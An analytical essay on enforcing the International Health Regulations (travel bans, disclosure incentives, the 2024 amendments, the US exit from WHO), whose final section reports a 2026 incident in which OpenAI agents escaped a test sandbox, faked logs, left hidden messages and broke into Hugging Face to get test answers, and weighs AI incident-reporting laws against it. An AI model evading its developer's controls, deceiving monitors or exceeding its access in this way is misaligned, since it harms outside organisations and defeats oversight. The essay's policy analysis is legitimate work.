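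Two South African tourism bodies said their members had lost more than a billion rand (about $62 million) in bookings within 48 hours. The head of one complained that the country was being "punished for its advanced genomic sequencing and its transparency", according to OFM's *Travel ban SA tourism industry loses over R1bn*. After surveying more than 600 businesses, the two bodies projected that firms would lose 78 percent of their expected trade from December to March if the bans stayed in place. The lost trade would be enough to support about 205,000 jobs a year.

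That projection probably overstates what the bans cost. It came from an industry lobbying against them, and it assumed that they would last until March, whereas Britain lifted its ban on 15 December and the United States had done so by early January. Some customers would also have stayed away because of the virus itself. IATA found that ticket sales for travel to, from and within South Africa fell from about 45 percent of their pre-pandemic level to about 7 percent in the first week of December. But domestic bookings, which foreign entry bans do not restrict, also dropped, to a low of 22 percent. No one has separated the effect of the bans from that of the virus. Even so, refunds on international tickets exceeded sales for a few days in early December, and bans by 90 countries must account for a good part of that.

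### Article 43 in practice

Article 43 obliges a state that turns travellers away to give WHO its scientific reasons. Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules* reports that Botswana's ambassador in Geneva, Athaliah Molokomme, said the 56 countries had not followed this procedure. She was speaking for 47 African states at a special session of the Health Assembly, days after the Omicron bans began. She did not say whether any of the 56 had sent WHO reasons, and WHO did not accuse any country by name in its advice that week.

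*Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) is the most thorough count of travel measures. Rhymer and Speare searched government, travel and news websites in March and April 2015, wrote to embassies where these were unclear, and found usable information for 187 of the 196 states. WHO had advised against general travel bans, but 43 states refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, mostly medical certificates or compulsory quarantine. These 58 states, 31 percent of the 187, went beyond WHO's advice or ignored it.

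The true peak was probably higher, since the search was done about seven months after WHO declared the emergency and some states had already relaxed their rules. But exceeding WHO's advice does not automatically breach Article 43, and Rhymer and Speare did not check how many of the 58 had given WHO their reasons. Compliance with Article 43's reporting duty is easy to verify by checking whether WHO received a letter, yet neither they nor Molokomme gave a figure for it. The IHR review committee on COVID-19 recommended clarifying states' responsibilities over travel measures, according to WFPHA's *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021).

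Some of the measures would have been hard to justify scientifically. Afghanistan required a doctor's certificate that the traveller was free of Ebola, but symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, and a laboratory test can miss the disease until the third day of symptoms. Iraq also required certificates but exempted holders of diplomatic passports. Australia stopped processing visas for citizens of the affected countries, though it maintained that this was not a travel ban.

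Both rich and poorer countries imposed bans. In 2015, ten of 55 high-income states refused entry, as did 18 of 55 lower-middle-income states. Bans were most common in the Americas (15 of 35 states) and Africa (18 of 44), while only one of 53 European states had one. South Africa and Botswana, the two countries that WHO later praised over Omicron, both had bans. A state that expects to impose bans at some times and face them at others has little reason to press for strict enforcement. Welsh finds that states have a mutual interest in not seeking reparations when others break the rules on trade and travel.

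### Restrictions during the 2026 Ebola epidemic

On 22 May 2026, WHO again formally recommended against suspending flights or refusing entry, and asked every state to report any travel measure it took (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). Only the DRC and Uganda had detected the virus by then, but the United States had already barred foreigners who had been in either country or in South Sudan. Canada imposed a similar ban for 90 days from 27 May. On 13 July the United States also barred its own citizens in the DRC from commercial flights home until they had spent 21 days in a third country. The European Union declined an American request to impose restrictions, saying there was no evidence they were needed. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reports these measures.

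Bans also affected more than the travellers they covered. KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because other countries would not admit crew who had recently passed through it. On 3 June WHO's Director-General said that blanket restrictions were disrupting supply chains and hindering the response (WHO, 2026). In 2014, incoming flights to Liberia had similarly fallen from 27 a week to six, and medical supplies and experts had more trouble getting in.

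Uganda contained its outbreak, but a month after the last new case Africa CDC was still asking the United States to lift its entry restriction on the country, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026). Kenya confirmed an imported case on 6 October, traced eight more infections to it, and found none after 19 October. Saudi Arabia nevertheless imposed restrictions on travellers from Kenya, which were still in force in early November. In allAfrica's *Africa CDC Stands With Kenya* (2026), the agency protested that broad bans "discourage the timely reporting of future outbreaks".

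Uganda's health ministry called the measures against it unfair, but Uganda had itself judged restrictions on a neighbour worthwhile. It had closed its border with the DRC and suspended direct flights, buses and ferries. In October it also barred transit passengers who had been in the DRC, because two infected travellers had passed through Uganda and tested positive only in Kenya and Nigeria, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026).

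### The incentive to disclose

A simple calculation shows how bans change a government's choice. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a government finds a dangerous outbreak. If it reports the outbreak, other countries will impose travel bans that cost it $100 million. If it conceals the outbreak, there is a 30 percent chance that outsiders will find out, and the resulting longer bans and loss of trust would cost it $250 million. The expected cost of concealment is 30 percent of $250 million, or $75 million, which is less than the cost of reporting. A government that looks only at these costs would therefore stay silent. It would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 40 percent.

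| Invented case | Cost of reporting ($ million) | Chance of discovery | Cost if discovered ($ million) | Expected cost of concealing ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30% | 250 | 75 | Conceal |
| Better outside detection | 100 | 50% | 250 | 125 | Report |
| $40 million in compensation for reporting | 60 | 30% | 250 | 75 | Report |
| Concealers treated no worse than reporters | 100 | 90% | 100 | 90 | Conceal |

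Outside detection makes it riskier for a government to stay silent, while compensation reduces what the country loses by reporting. Compensation need not cover the whole loss, and in this example anything above $25 million is enough, but the promise has to be credible. In November 2026, Africa CDC said that donors had disbursed only about 1 billion of the 3 billion they had pledged for the Ebola response. If a government expects to receive a third of what it is promised, a pledge of $60 million is worth $20 million to it, which is too little to change its decision.

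In the last row, other countries respond to a report exactly as they would to a discovered cover-up. A government then expects to lose less by hiding an outbreak than by reporting it, unless outside detection is certain, because getting caught brings the same response as reporting. Bans on countries that report therefore also make surveillance by outsiders less useful.

The calculation ignores some reasons to report. A concealed outbreak can grow and kill more of the government's own citizens, and a government that reports may get laboratory help and medicines. But it also ignores that the politicians who decide may be out of office before anyone discovers what they hid. The chance of discovery varies a great deal too. An outbreak in a remote district may never turn up anywhere else, while a variant spreading among air passengers will soon turn up in a foreign laboratory. Omicron turned up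 in California within a week of South Africa's report, though the report may have prompted the test.

### Whether border measures buy time

Governments sometimes have better reasons than panic for imposing travel bans. The best evidence for bans cited here comes from Canada, which stopped flights from India for five months in 2021 because of an earlier variant, Delta. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* used virus genomes to trace 206 introductions of Delta into Canada during the ban. Its model predicted about 1,109 without the ban. The ban may therefore have prevented some 900 introductions and the roughly 700,000 diagnosed cases that would have resulted from them.

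The estimate of cases avoided is very uncertain, ranging from about 69,000 to 716,000, and it assumes that the prevented introductions would have spread much as the observed ones did. The estimated benefit also fell, from about 8,100 cases avoided per day until the end of June to about 1,500 per day after that, as Delta took hold elsewhere and arrived by other routes. The delay was still substantial, at a time when a few more weeks could be used to vaccinate people.

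The record of travel bans against Omicron is much worse. The variant was dominant in Britain by 15 December, three weeks after South Africa reported it. In January 2022 WHO's emergency committee concluded that the bans' failure to limit its spread showed "the ineffectiveness of such measures over time", according to Philippine News Agency's *WHO says Covid-19 pandemic still 'an extraordinary event'*. The phrase "over time" leaves open the possibility that a ban might still delay a virus it cannot keep out. WHO's advice in November had accepted delay as a legitimate aim, to be pursued by screening, testing and quarantine.

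The case for bans is weaker for Ebola, because people are infectious only once they have symptoms and good contact tracing can stop an imported case, as Kenya showed. There is still some case for them, because WHO relies on screening travellers as they leave, which cannot catch someone who is infected but still feels well. In 2014, one passenger from Liberia led to 19 further infections in Nigeria. Closing a land border is harder to defend. WHO warns that it pushes people onto unmonitored paths, and PBS's *Uganda closes its border with Congo* notes that the border between Uganda and the DRC has many of them.

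WHO's blanket advice against travel bans was probably too strict for a fast-spreading respiratory virus. Article 43 is more flexible, but it requires scientific evidence, which is hardest to provide in the first days of an outbreak, when little is known about the virus and a ban could do the most good. A rule that allowed short restrictions with an automatic end date, and paid the country that reported the outbreak, would fit the evidence better than the current rule, which states routinely ignore.

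### Whether fear of bans delays reports

WHO's Director-General has presented the deterrent effect as a fact, saying in Bunia on 30 May 2026 that travel bans and border closures "discourage the transparency that saves lives" (WHO (2026)). In 2022, the emergency committee said only that bans *may* discourage rapid reporting, according to Tourism Update's *WHO recommends easing/lifting of COVID-19 travel restrictions*.

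The committee's wording is closer to what has been established. There is good evidence that governments have an economic motive to delay reporting. During SARS, hotels in China lost 80 percent of their guests, and *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites an estimate that the outbreak cost the world economy $40 billion. But this does not prove that a government acted on that motive. China's slow disclosure in January 2020 is equally consistent with fear of restrictions and with a wish to avoid alarm at home.

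Several governments have also reported outbreaks after seeing other countries face travel bans for doing so. Uganda disclosed its outbreak in 2026 despite South Africa's experience, and Kenya disclosed its first case after months of American restrictions on Uganda. These cases show that bans do not always deter reporting, but not how often they do, because any outbreak that a government successfully hid would be missing from the record. A proper test would compare reporting delays for similar diseases between countries that have similar laboratories but more or less to lose from a ban.

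Travel bans could also discourage governments from looking for outbreaks in the first place. South Africa found Omicron because it had invested in sequencing virus genomes, and a finance minister elsewhere might conclude from the bans that such a laboratory is a liability. This is also an inference, and would be even harder to test.

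## Enforcement, the 2024 amendments and the United States' exit

A state that breaks the International Health Regulations (IHR) faces no fine or trade penalty. Another state can open a dispute with it, and WHO can tell other governments or the public that it is not cooperating. When governments revised the IHR in 2024, after COVID-19, they added no penalties and created a committee that can advise states but not judge them. The United States, which had proposed a stronger committee, rejected the amendments and then left WHO.

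### Disputes between states

Under Article 56, two states in a dispute must first try negotiation or another peaceful method, such as mediation. If that fails, they may agree to refer the matter to WHO's Director-General, who must try to settle it. Arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration is the last step, available only after good offices and mediation have failed (Villarreal, 2022), and it requires both states' consent. A state can accept compulsory arbitration in advance, but only towards states that have done the same, so a government that expects complaints can decline to do so.

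No state is known to have taken a case to arbitration under Article 56. States could have done so over China's conduct in January 2020, for example, or the travel bans over Omicron. But few states want a ruling against bans they may impose themselves, and late notification is hard to prove. Some plaintiffs have gone to domestic courts instead. In March 2025 a US federal court ordered China to pay the state of Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment during the pandemic. China took no part in the case, which was based on American law, not the IHR.

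Legal scholars disagree about whether better dispute settlement would help. *Mending Dispute Resolution under the International Health Regulations* argues that it would deter violations, and proposes a body to give guidance, a formal adjudication procedure, and recourse to binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice. States could use these before or during a crisis. *Administering Post COVID Inoculations* concludes that China breached Articles 6 and 7, the duties to notify WHO and to share all relevant information about an unusual event, but that neither a court ruling nor countermeasures by other states would help prevent another pandemic. It calls for a compliance committee at WHO. The second view seems more realistic, because stronger courts would still need the consent of the states most likely to be sued, and an outbreak is usually over long before a court can rule.

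### Publicity

When a state declines WHO's help, WHO's main recourse is to tell other states what it knows. The 2024 amendments slightly strengthened this provision by changing "may" in the 2005 text to "should". Article 11 sets stricter conditions for telling the public. WHO may publish what a state has reported in confidence only if it is already free to share that information with other states, other information about the event is already public, and people need an authoritative account.

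Tanzania has tested WHO's use of publicity three times, with mixed results:

- In September 2019 WHO stated publicly that Tanzania had not shared clinical details or test results for patients with suspected Ebola, despite repeated requests. The government maintained that it had no Ebola.
- In May 2020 Tanzania stopped publishing COVID-19 figures. WHO appealed to it to resume, but it did so only in 2021, after President John Magufuli had died and his successor had changed course.
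- In January 2025 WHO announced suspected cases of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. The health minister replied that tests were negative. Within a week the president confirmed a case, with WHO's Director-General beside her.

Publicity had little effect in 2020 on a president who denied that there was a problem. It probably helped in 2025, when WHO had its own information from inside the country and the president then in office was willing to cooperate.

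WHO's constitution provides for one real sanction. The Health Assembly may suspend a member's vote and the services it receives if the member fails to pay its dues, or "in other exceptional circumstances". It suspended South Africa's vote in 1964 over apartheid, but no state is known to have lost its vote for breaking the IHR.

### What governments proposed and what they adopted

In January 2022 the United States proposed amendments that would have given the IHR a compliance committee and set deadlines for WHO as well as for states. The table compares the proposal's main points on compliance, as set out in a 2022 World Health Assembly document, with the text that the Assembly adopted in 2024.

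| | American proposal, 2022 | Adopted text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the committee | Six government experts from each WHO region | All State Parties |
| Main task | Examine information about compliance and recommend improvements | Support implementation, especially cooperation and financing |
| Fact-finding | Ask for more information, and visit a state with its consent | None specified |
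| WHO's request for verification | Within 24 hours of receiving a report | No deadline |
| If a state does not accept WHO's help | After 48 hours, WHO must share information if the risk is grave enough | WHO should share information if the risk is grave enough, with no deadline |

Even the American version had no penalties, and its committee would have needed an invitation to enter a country. But the committee could have examined a particular state's conduct and reported on it to the Health Assembly every year.

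At the Assembly in May 2022, Botswana, speaking for African states, objected to fast-tracking the American package and wanted to consider it together with other reforms. The Assembly adopted only shorter deadlines for future amendments and left the rest to a working group. African states later proposed their own committee, which would be open to all State Parties and would focus as much on helping poorer countries as on their performance. The committee that was eventually created looks more like the African proposal than the American one.

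*The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) describes compliance, financing and equity as among the most contentious subjects of the talks. Gostin sat on the WHO committee that reviewed the proposed amendments, and Phelan advised member states. They report that the negotiations nearly collapsed before the Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session. Much of the drafting was done in private, so it is hard to say which governments blocked stronger review. Some could have had reasons other than having something to hide. For a poor country, a committee that examined its missing laboratories but not the missing aid would have covered only half of the bargain.

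In parallel talks on a pandemic agreement, a separate treaty, a 2023 draft included universal peer review as one of two options for monitoring preparedness, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Implementation and Compliance in International Law*. States have so far joined such reviews only voluntarily. The Assembly adopted the agreement in 2025, but it is not yet open for signature because governments are still negotiating an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits from them. They plan to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2027 or to an earlier special session, according to WHO (2026).

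### The new committee and the other amendments

Article 54 bis establishes the States Parties Committee for the Implementation of the International Health Regulations to promote learning, the exchange of good practice and cooperation. Under the article, the committee is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and must work in a non-adversarial and non-punitive way, meeting at least once every two years. It cannot rule that a state has broken the IHR or order a remedy.

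The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) also requires each state to have a National IHR Authority to coordinate implementation across its government, and to adjust its laws if necessary. This addresses a weakness, because the focal point that sends messages to WHO may have no influence over the ministries responsible for farms, borders or nuclear plants. An authority with more standing could get information from those ministries faster, but it could not overrule a president who wanted the information kept secret.

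The amendments also created a level of alarm above the PHEIC, called a "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely across several states, exceeded the capacity of their health systems, and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid and equitable international action involving whole governments and societies. The Director-General decides whether an event qualifies. The new term may get more attention from heads of government, but it gives WHO no power to compel them. WHO's recommendations remain "non-binding advice" at both levels, and its new duty to help countries get medicines and vaccines also applies at both.

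Article 44 bis creates a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to analyse funding gaps, identify available sources, help states apply to them and encourage voluntary contributions. It is closer to a broker than to a fund with its own money. States also promise to maintain or increase their domestic funding as necessary, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". These provisions offer more than the 2005 text did, but they don't guarantee money that a health ministry could include in its budget for a laboratory.

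The amendments broadened the core capacities to include prevention and preparedness but kept the old deadline, which had long passed for nearly all states.

A state affected by another's travel restrictions could already ask for consultations, but now the Director-General may help to arrange them. What the two sides share stays confidential unless they agree otherwise. The Director-General's help might make it easier for Uganda or Kenya to talk to a government that has banned their travellers, but it does not oblige that government to lift the ban. Phelan and Gostin regret that the amendments did not clarify the rules on travel restrictions, and think this could delay reporting.

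### The committee's first year

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, and the Assembly had asked for the committee to hold its first meeting within a year. WHO scheduled the meeting for 31 August to 2 September 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026), no draft of the committee's terms of reference was available six weeks before the meeting.

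The meeting's main business was to settle how the committee, its technical subcommittee and the financial mechanism would work. The terms for all three required consensus, so any one state could block them. The draft described the committee as "a forum and a community of practice" based on collaboration and peer learning. The committee would discuss core capacities, funding, border measures and how states handle acute events. Adherence to the IHR's administrative requirements was the item closest to a compliance check.

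In *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, written for Third World Network, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) criticise the draft less for its weak control over states than for its lack of control over WHO. The amended Article 13 requires WHO to publish assessments of which medical products are needed in an emergency and whether they are available. They write that WHO had released no such information for the 2026 Ebola epidemic. They also object that the committee's chair and vice-chair would select the subcommittee's experts with the help of WHO staff, and that its reports could be presentations instead of published documents.

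There is a case for supervising WHO closely, because governments that have to report on their own performance will ask what they get in return. But a committee that supervised states only loosely would do nothing about a government that withholds laboratory results. For now, the formal check on states is the yearly report to the Health Assembly, which delegates in one of the Assembly's main committees "noted" in May 2026.

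### The United States rejects the amendments and leaves

In July 2025, one day before the deadline, the United States rejected the 2024 amendments. In *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the Department of Health and Human Services claims that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. This is wrong, because the amended text still defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding and affirms each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The department's objections to vague wording and a rushed process have more substance. The amendments rely on broad terms such as "solidarity", and governments settled the final text at the last minute, although they had been negotiating for well over a year.

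The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump announced it. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives as the main reasons WHO's mishandling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, and its lack of independence from member states' political influence. The statement accuses WHO of declaring an emergency too late and praising China despite signs of underreporting. It also says that China refused to hand over genetic sequences from early patients or information about the Wuhan laboratories.

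The Independent Panel's findings and the Associated Press recordings partly support these complaints about WHO. But the two American statements conflict. In July the administration rejected the largest reform of the IHR since 2005, saying it gave WHO too much power, and six months later it left WHO partly because WHO had not reformed. To get information out of China, WHO would need more authority over governments, including the American one.

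WHO said it regretted the decision, which in its view made both the United States and the rest of the world less safe. The two also disagreed about unpaid dues. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid what it owed for the current financial year. According to press reports in January 2026, it left owing about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, and the administration denied that it had to pay before leaving. WHO has no practical way to collect the money. It usually responds to arrears by suspending a member's vote, which would not deter a country that is leaving.

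Whether the 2005 text still binds the United States is less clear than either side's statements suggest. Rejecting an amendment leaves the earlier version in force for that state. Leaving WHO is also separate from leaving the IHR, as Phelan and Gostin point out, and countries outside WHO can be parties. The IHR set out how such countries can join and later withdraw, but include no procedure written for a member that quits WHO. One could argue that the country's obligations ended with its WHO membership, since they arose from it. But in July 2025 the administration warned that the amendments would become binding "regardless of the United States' withdrawal from the WHO", so it evidently expected the IHR to keep applying after the country left.

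The better reading is therefore that the United States still has to notify WHO of dangerous outbreaks and answer its questions. But the department said in January that it would deal with WHO only in a limited way, to complete the withdrawal. If the United States applied that policy to an outbreak, it would breach the 2005 text, and nobody could do much about it.

### Other states that opted out

The amendments did not take effect for 14 of the 196 States Parties in September 2025, but some of the 14 had not rejected them. States that had refused the shorter deadlines adopted in 2022 had until 19 March 2026 to decide, according to a letter from WHO (2024).

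Five European Union members rejected the 2024 amendments: Austria, the Czech Republic, Italy, the Netherlands and Slovakia. The European Commission reports that Austria, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands could not complete domestic approval in time. Under the opt-out system, a government that still needs its parliament's approval must reject an amendment to avoid being bound by it, so these three rejections are weak evidence of hostility to the IHR. Israel's health minister also announced a rejection in July 2025.

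In February 2025, Argentina followed the United States in announcing that it would leave WHO. Reservations, by which a state accepts the rules with exceptions, have been rarer. When the 2005 text took effect, only India and the United States had filed any. The US reservation concerned the division of powers between the federal government and the states.

### Would penalties work better?

A penalty can discourage concealment on the day a government discovers an outbreak and encourage it two weeks later. In the earlier invented example about travel bans, reporting cost the government $100 million and concealment carried a 30 percent chance of a $250 million loss, so concealment had the lower expected cost. This version adds a $100 million fine for failing to report on time.

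| Invented case with a $100 million fine | Cost of reporting ($ million) | Expected cost of concealing ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline not yet passed | 100 | 30% of 350 = 105 | Report |
| Deadline already missed | 100 + 100 = 200 | 30% of 350 = 105 | Conceal |

Once a government is late in reporting an outbreak, reporting it means admitting the breach and certainly paying the fine. A smaller fine for states that come forward late would weaken this deterrent. But someone would still have to establish when officials knew about the outbreak, and WHO has no power to search a ministry's files.

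This is the best argument for the soft approach, since WHO depends on governments for most of what it learns after the first rumour. The opposing argument is that promises carry little weight when breaking them has no consequences. States that ignored the deadline for core capacities received only a reminder. China withheld information in January 2020 and later refused to share data about the earliest patients, and it faced no penalty under the IHR. These cases fit the enforcement view of compliance, and the new committee does nothing to increase the consequences of a breach.

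Defenders of soft rules also say that such rules keep states participating and talking to each other. The American exit weakens this claim, because the largest donor left WHO even though the IHR had no penalties and the amendments added none. However, tougher rules would not necessarily have kept it in. The administration said it objected to the amendments because they reduced US sovereignty, and a committee with powers of inspection would have given it a stronger reason to object. Any state can opt out of an amendment within ten months, so stricter rules would probably bind fewer states, and the states they were meant for might be the first to opt out. An AI agreement with an easy exit would have the same problem.

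Other treaties use measures that fall between advice and punishment. *Lessons from the Paris Agreement for International Pandemic Law and Beyond* argues that dispute settlement is an outdated way to think about compliance, because it deals with individual disputes, often between two states and after the damage is done. The Paris Agreement on climate change has a compliance committee of 12 experts that is also non-punitive. But when a country fails to submit its climate plan or a required report, the committee must take up the case, even without the country's consent, and can publish a finding of that failure. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, goes further by funding poorer countries' compliance, restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out, and allowing its members to suspend a violator's rights under the treaty. The trade measures would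 work badly for health, because fear of much the same reaction makes governments hide outbreaks.

The Paris model would be easier to copy. WHO knows when it sent each verification request, when the reply came, and which states have given reasons for their travel bans. It could publish this information by country once an event was over, without judging anyone's motives. Some governments would respond by sending empty replies on time, so WHO would also need to record whether each reply contained any information. Publication would have put a missed deadline on record without an inquiry, though it would not have forced China to release the genome in January 2020. At its May 2027 session, the Health Assembly has to review how the amended IHR are working, and it could take up the idea then.

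## The Hugging Face breach and the rules for reporting AI incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability, to get the test's answers. OpenAI told the public voluntarily. A California official later said the event had not met the threshold for a report under the state's AI safety law.

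### How the breach came to light

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's monitoring software flagged a suspicious pattern, and that staff then fixed the vulnerability, replaced stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. At the time of the disclosure, the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

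OpenAI (2026) published a preliminary account on 21 July. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other companies' services. Its longer account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows that the trouble began two months before the disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
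| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity crashes an internal server |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and the public |

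OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible about a day after finding out, which is roughly the time the IHR allow a government. But it found out only on 20 July, almost eight weeks after the first observations in May, partly because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. The Ebola epidemic in the DRC was also discovered late and disclosed promptly, although OpenAI had far better means of noticing a problem than a clinic in Ituri.

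Outsiders can check only part of this account. OpenAI gave two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, access for an independent investigation. Mission Local reports that the investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that the researchers agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had investigated the incident. California's version of how OpenAI discovered the incident also differs from OpenAI's. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its August account, OpenAI instead credited its own alert. This difference matters for any reporting law because a company that learns of its incidents from the victims can't report the ones that victims miss.

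### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, but any developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it became law, gives four kinds:

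- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

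"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

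New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Reporting deadlines vary more than the definition does.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
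| California, if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours from discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Has applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

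The EU duty applies to providers of general AI models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies may sign the EU's code of practice for these models to show that they comply. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

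The five-day limit fits the Hugging Face breach most closely, because the code counts cyberattacks among the breaches that limit covers. Whether it applies is still arguable, because EU duties apply to models that a company puts on the market. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

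In a report to California, the developer gives only the date of the event, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's emergency office must send the legislature an anonymised summary every year, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then the public can't tell whether companies are filing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

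### One event under two tests

The IHR's decision instrument requires a report when a government answers "yes" to any two of four questions, and it counts possible harm as well as harm done. No AI law uses these questions, but they adapt fairly easily:

- Has the event done serious harm, or could it?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Could it spread, either into other organisations' systems or because other developers' models are likely to behave in the same way?
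- Might governments or customers restrict the developer's products because of it?

On 20 July OpenAI would have had to answer "yes" to at least three of the four questions. Agents with stolen credentials in another company's production systems could do serious harm, whatever they were looking for. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. The agents had already entered several outside services, so the event had spread. The fourth answer is less certain, but OpenAI could hardly have ruled out a reaction from regulators.

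It is much less certain whether SB 53 covers the breach. The first three categories do not apply. No one died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the third category covers loss of control only if someone is hurt. According to the committee's analysis, amendments had limited some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. Without that change, the third category would probably have covered the breach.

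That leaves the fourth category, and a developer must report only if every element of it is present.

| Element of the fourth category | For | Against | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents left hidden messages and faked parts of their activity logs | They may simply have used every means to finish the task | Probably yes |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | They bypassed the limits on internet access | Their aim was to get test answers | Probably yes |
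| It was outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The test was meant to elicit hacking in isolation, with no deception of OpenAI | It happened during a safety evaluation | Probably yes |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a cyberattack that no human had directed | Harm was slight and far from the law's scale | Disputed |

Arnold and Llerena found every element uncertain when they went through the definition in July. They noted that public reporting did not then show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR report in late August supplied some evidence that they had, including the faked logs, so the case for deception is now stronger than it was in July. KQED reads the exclusion for evaluations more broadly than Arnold and Llerena do, and writes that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was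 running. Their narrower reading fits the wording better, because the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Some of the earlier rule-breaking happened in training runs, which neither reading would exclude.

The last element is the hardest to satisfy. The breach involved two of the kinds of conduct that the law associates with catastrophe, a cyberattack without human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. But the law also requires evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and Arnold and Llerena think this incident fell far short of that. OpenAI's own description of the breach as a "warning shot" for the world suggests otherwise.

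Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI and METR published their full findings more than two weeks later. Snow may have been right, but an agency that relies on a company's first description of an event can easily reach a conclusion before it has the relevant facts. Arnold and Llerena make a similar objection to the law itself. Officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or what an incident implies about future risk, until they have the information that a report is supposed to provide.

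The two tests also differ in when they would have required a report.

| What OpenAI staff knew | Test of possible danger | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: an agent has reached the internet and is leaving messages for others | Probably report | Almost certainly no duty |
| 5 July: agents' activity has crashed a server, and someone has to block a route to greater access | Probably report | Doubtful |
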